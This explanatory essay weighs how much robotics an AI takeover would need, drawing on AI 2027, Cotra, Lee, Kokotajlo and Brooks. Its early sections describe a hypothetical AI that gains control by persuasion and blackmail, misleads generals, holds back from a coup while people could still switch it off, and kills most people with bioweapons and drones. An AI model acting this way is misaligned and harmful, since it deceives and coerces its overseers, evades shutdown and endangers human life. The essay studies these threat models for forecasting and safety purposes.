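"Takeover" can mean at least three outcomes, which require very different amounts of physical work. For example, an AI could still run the world if it kept people alive to do its repairs.

| Outcome | Physical work it needs | Who or what could do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI gains political and military control | Keeping computers, power stations and weapons running | The people who do it now |
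| AI kills or disables most people | Making weapons and getting them to their targets | People, existing factories, drones |
| AI survives without people | Every job in mining, power, chipmaking and repair | Robots and other machines only |

### Control without robots

In AI 2027, Agent-5 gains political control mostly by talking. By December 2027 it advises senior officials over video calls, brokers favours between politicians, and perhaps blackmails one when it is sure nobody will find out. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. In 2028 it convinces American generals that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and they speed up its deployment in the armed forces.

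In AI 2027, people have probably lost their last chance to keep control before the robot build-up starts, so poor robot hands wouldn't change that date. They could, however, give people longer to reverse the loss. Agent-5 avoids an open coup in December 2027 because people could probably still "pull the plug", but by late 2029 the AIs could overpower everyone. If poor hands kept robots from working in power stations until, say, 2033, people would have several more years when they could switch the AI off. In the scenario they wouldn't try, because the AI has captured their governments and most people have come to trust it. The delay would help only if something made people suspicious during those years.

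The killing in mid-2030, with biological weapons and drones, doesn't need dexterous robots either. Making weapons can be delicate work, but people could do it, and the main obstacle is that they might refuse. Coefficient Giving points out that the most dangerous physical actions now require several people to agree. Robots could remove this safeguard long before they could replace every worker. Attacking world leaders and running a biology laboratory without human help are both much narrower jobs than an electrician's, and Coefficient Giving suggests that a system able to do either might be enough for a catastrophe.

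### An AI that still needs electricians

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, along with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The robots would have to maintain the grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct new buildings to house the chips. Later they would have to find new materials and sources of power as the old ones ran out.

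An AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would eventually shut down too. Cotra therefore treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for killing everyone, but not for taking control. She thinks AIs could plausibly keep firm control of the world while depending on people for key physical tasks.

An AI could be clever enough to run everything and still not be self-sufficient. If people still maintained the power stations, it might not be able to replace them with robots before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that red tape, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay deployment in the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because the industry is lightly regulated and keen to automate itself.

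Driverless taxis still depend on people for some small tasks. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes an app through which Waymo pays people about $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but some first sent a request for a human to check their camera images. So many requests arrived at once that stopped cars blocked junctions. A robot economy that needed human help with one job in a hundred could stall in the same way if no people were left to help.

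But robots wouldn't have to be as good as people for the AI to survive. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three levels of automation:

| Level | What would happen if people stopped working |
| --- | --- |
| Adequacy | Output would collapse, but machines could just barely keep producing |
| Parity | Output would fall, but by less than if the AIs stopped |
| Supremacy | Output would rise |

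Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters make it far more productive but would all stop without people. An AI that only wanted to outlast humanity would need adequacy in making chips, electricity and robots. Its robots could therefore be slow, as long as they repaired machines faster than the machines broke down.

As an illustration, suppose a robot works for H hours between breakdowns, a human mechanic would need W hours to repair it, and robots make repairs s times more slowly than people. The share of all robot time that goes into repairing robots is then

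s × W / H

A robot that breaks down once a week might work 140 hours between repairs. If each repair takes a person 10 hours, robots working at human speed would spend 7% of their time on repairs. Robots three times slower would spend 21%, and robots ten times slower would spend 71%, leaving little time for work in mines and power stations. If they broke down only every 7,000 hours, even the robots ten times slower than people would spend just 1.4%. So clumsy robots could keep up with repairs if they were durable, unless there was some essential repair they couldn't do at all.

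The argument assumes an AI that wants to keep existing and knows how much it depends on people. The AI in AI 2027 fits this description because it waits unusually long to be sure of winning. An AI that overestimated its robots, or whose goal didn't require it to survive, might kill people even if its robots' hands were too poor to keep it running for long afterwards.

### People as the AI's hands

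An AI without good robots could use people instead, for example by paying them, as in the special economic zones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo compared a worker whom an AI coaches by phone to a "moist robot".

An AI could also persuade people to help it. Coefficient Giving notes that several people have already believed an AI was sentient and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. Cotra adds that an AI could manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure that would later make human help unnecessary.

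Workers the AI can't replace have power over it because they could strike, damage equipment or turn off the electricity. To do that, they would have to know what they were working for and act together. Even then, an electrician who refused to repair a transformer might cut off power to a hospital as well as a data centre. An AI that can talk any unskilled person through the job can replace individual strikers, but not all of them at once.

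How much power people keep depends partly on how many of them the AI needs, because an AI might be able to hold a few hundred people captive in secret but could hardly hold ten million. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 discussion in the magazine Asterisk between Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. She thinks that once they need only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to support a takeover.

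Lee doubts that a few thousand workers would ever be enough, because someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile, climb telephone poles to replace cables, and crawl under buildings to connect them. Even if a robot does 99% of each job, a person has to be nearby for the last 1%. He first suggested tens of millions, then said he didn't know whether it was millions or hundreds of millions. He also hopes people wouldn't put up with a society in which an AI told them what to do through an earpiece.

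Many of Lee's examples are awkward manual jobs in places robots can hardly see into. Better touch could lower the number of people an AI needs, and so reduce people's leverage, well before it made the AI self-sufficient.

### When could AI do without people?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in her January post she also said it might arrive within five, by early 2031. In AI 2027, the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Cotra expects rapid change, but she doesn't expect self-sufficiency that soon.

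Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

The two disagree about what is wrong with today's robots. Factories already make thousands of humanoids a year, and Cotra suspects they aren't very useful mainly because their software is bad. If so, better software would make existing bodies valuable, and the remaining question would be how many the AI needed. She acknowledges that their hands may also lack dexterity and touch feedback.

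Lee thinks robot bodies lack hands with the many touch sensors, precise movements and flexible joints that let human hands pick things up without crushing them. He thinks they also lack endurance at a reasonable price. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Once a robot with all the necessary abilities exists, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

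His favourite precedent is Starship, a company whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that carry lunches. When he visited six years earlier, the robots worked well and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but its robots are still not widespread, which he blames on some combination of reliability, human maintenance and thin profit margins. Since these robots have no hands, their slow spread is evidence that problems other than touch hold robots back. It is weaker evidence about AI 2027, where a government-backed AI builds robots for a military race and can ignore profit margins.

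### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them, and much of this knowledge isn't in any book. Some of it is presumably manual, such as how a fitting feels when it is seated properly.

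Cotra replies that companies will train AIs to do these jobs because it is profitable, so the AIs would have learned much of this knowledge before the people disappeared. She adds that very capable AIs could work out the rest by reading the textbooks and doing the job badly at first. The second reply is more convincing for machine settings than for rare repairs, where each failed attempt may break a part that takes months to replace.

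Clara Collier, who interviewed them, suggested that chip factories would be especially profitable to automate. Lee wasn't sure, because machines already do most of the routine work and the remaining workers are often there to fix them. Cotra answered that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can make, so making new factories easier to staff would be worth a lot. Collier then asked who would bother to automate the thousands of small suppliers. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do it. She thinks robots could learn many physical skills at about the same time from one broad body of data, as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing.

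In Planned Obsolescence she sketches a timeline of about five years, in which AIs become barely able to do AI research without people in the next couple of years, reach parity a couple of years later, and reach supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs could learn new skills, including controlling robots, from a tiny fraction of the data that today's systems need. She thinks self-sufficiency would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines. In this future, the shortage of touch recordings would matter much less, but durable hands would still be scarce.

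### What would change their minds

Cotra would like to know why robots don't have good hands. If somebody could build a great one for $100 million, the problem is cost, which tends to fall with experience. If nobody knows how to build one, the delay could be much longer. She suggests plotting the quality of robot hands and humanoid production over time. She would also expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robot software stopped improving over the next couple of years. She most wants someone to map the whole supply chain behind AI and count how many people it needs each year.

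Lee would watch how many humanoids there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired. He expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs while people carry parts, unload trucks and fix breakdowns. Cotra would count this as progress towards self-sufficiency, but Lee thinks people could remain essential for a very long time. If employers increasingly used humanoids as direct replacements for workers, he would change his mind and could imagine robots doing everything after another decade or so.

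Price and reliability seem to matter at least as much to Lee's forecast as a robot's sense of touch, despite his praise of the human hand. He says that very cheap, reliable humanoids with "crappy hands" could still do most tasks, perhaps after someone had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. A rapid rise in the number of such robots would be evidence that he was wrong.

### Very small machines

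AIs might become self-sufficient without robot hands. Cotra can imagine superintelligent AIs directing people and robots in laboratories until they produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves without factories, as bacteria already do. People would do the laboratory work that requires dexterity, and the finished machines wouldn't need it.

Lee accepts that smart enough AIs would probably find something, but thinks it could take a new kind of technology and decades of work. But his own doubts about robots make the biological route look more attractive. He points out that a cut finger heals, and that no ordinary manufacturing process can make anything similar. Lee and Cotra disagree about how quickly an AI far smarter than people could invent radically new technology, and experiments with robot fingertips won't settle that. Cotra finds it hard to assign the biological route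 a very low probability. If it worked quickly, the quality of robot touch would hardly affect the date of a takeover.

### Kokotajlo's order of events

Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo how likely it was that AIs would have to build very capable robots to take over. He didn't say they would have to. He expects companies to automate AI research first and reach superintelligence while the outside world still looks much as it does today. He expects whoever is in charge at that point to want robots for many reasons, including making money, fixing roads and competing with China.

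He asks listeners to picture something like Tesla's Optimus connected to a data centre full of superintelligences, which steer its arms as it welds and screws parts into place. He says they would learn to control it "incredibly fast", because superintelligences by definition need no more data than a person does. He thinks manufacturing enough robots is the bigger bottleneck, and he doesn't mention touch in this part of the interview.

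But fast learning alone doesn't solve the sensing problem. The woman who lit a match with numb fingertips was slow even with a human brain, and superintelligences would also have to cope with whatever the robot's sensors missed.

Kokotajlo and Lee both compare robots to aeroplanes, which fly faster than birds but can't heal themselves or land on a branch. Kokotajlo takes this to mean that people may keep a few niche advantages for a while, but that these won't stop robots from transforming the economy. Lee takes it to mean that machines may lack something essential for decades. Both could be right, because a niche human advantage in repair work would matter a great deal only once people were no longer around to do the repairs.

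Rodriguez also asked how much regulation, lobbying and slow adoption would hold things up. "Enormously," Kokotajlo replied. "That's why it takes a whole year in AI 2027." The scenario guesses that superintelligence could convert factories five times faster than in wartime. Kokotajlo argues that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. He acknowledges that this is a rough guess, and it assumes that better management can keep speeding up physical work.

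Brooks notes that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he calls very high for a complex technology. At that rate, launches double about every 26 months. A superintelligence that expanded output twice as fast would double it every 13 months, close to the one-year doubling time in AI 2027. Rocket launches are a poor stand-in for a whole economy, but the comparison makes the scenario's growth rate seem less absurd.

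### Brooks's dates

In 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. He updated them in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction | Earliest date |
| --- | --- |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 |
| A robot can get around almost any US home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one |
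| A robot can help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 |
| A robot can carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use |

His latest date for the hands is 2040, to which he adds "I hope!" In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, robots match human dexterity for most movements in May 2028, at least a year and a half before his earliest date.

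Brooks now thinks several of these dates were too optimistic. He hasn't seen a solid demonstration of a robot doing even one of the care tasks reliably, and he expects useful care robots "much, much further away" than 2028. One of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and he hasn't seen a robot cope with the stairs and clutter of a real home, though these are problems of vision and balance more than touch.

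More recently, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), Brooks predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". This fits the older dates only if dexterous hands become common in the last few years before 2040. "Pathetic" is also hard to score, since Brooks doesn't name a test that a hand would have to pass.

His record deserves some weight. By his own count, his predictions have been slightly too optimistic overall, although readers in 2018 thought them very pessimistic. He also checks for hidden human help before he accepts that a machine works alone, which is the right standard for self-sufficiency. But he grades his own predictions, and many of them give only an earliest date, so they can be proved wrong only if the technology arrives before then. His predictions and his ten-year figure for profitable humanoids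 also reflect how fast human engineers work.

### Markets, prices and GDP

Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, gives a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks will be available for about $20,000 by 2030. It lists cheap Chinese manufacturing and progress in learning from video among the factors in favour. A robot that learned to fold towels and load dishwashers by sight might qualify, so the forecast is mostly about price and software.

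In two Metaculus questions, forecasters expect four or five robotics companies to be worth more than $100 billion before 2032, and household robots in the US to meet three or four of the criteria for "large diffusion" before 2033. These forecasts suggest that people expect a big robotics industry soon, but a company can become very valuable without building a robot hand that could repair a power station.

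The scenario *Android Dreams* (2025) draws on conversations with researchers and on its author's experience with Tesla's Optimus and at DYNA Robotics. It calls robotics the hardest domain of AI, but expects research breakthroughs, investment and rivalry with Chinese manufacturing to drive rapid growth. It predicts that robots controlled by AI models will account for half of the world's GDP by 2045, which is 15 years after robots have filled large parts of the ocean in AI 2027.

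### Whose dates depend on touch

If a company unveiled a cheap, durable hand tomorrow that could feel as much as a human one, Brooks would have to bring his 2036 date forward, because his prediction is about dexterity itself. The hand would resolve one of Lee's two complaints about robot bodies, but he would still worry about batteries, repair bills and tacit knowledge, and probably still expect a wait of decades. Cotra might move her date a little, since she wants to know more about the limits of robot hands but thinks software matters more. Kokotajlo's forecast would hardly change, because it already assumes that the hands are good enough. None of the four has estimated how many years limited touch adds to the wait.
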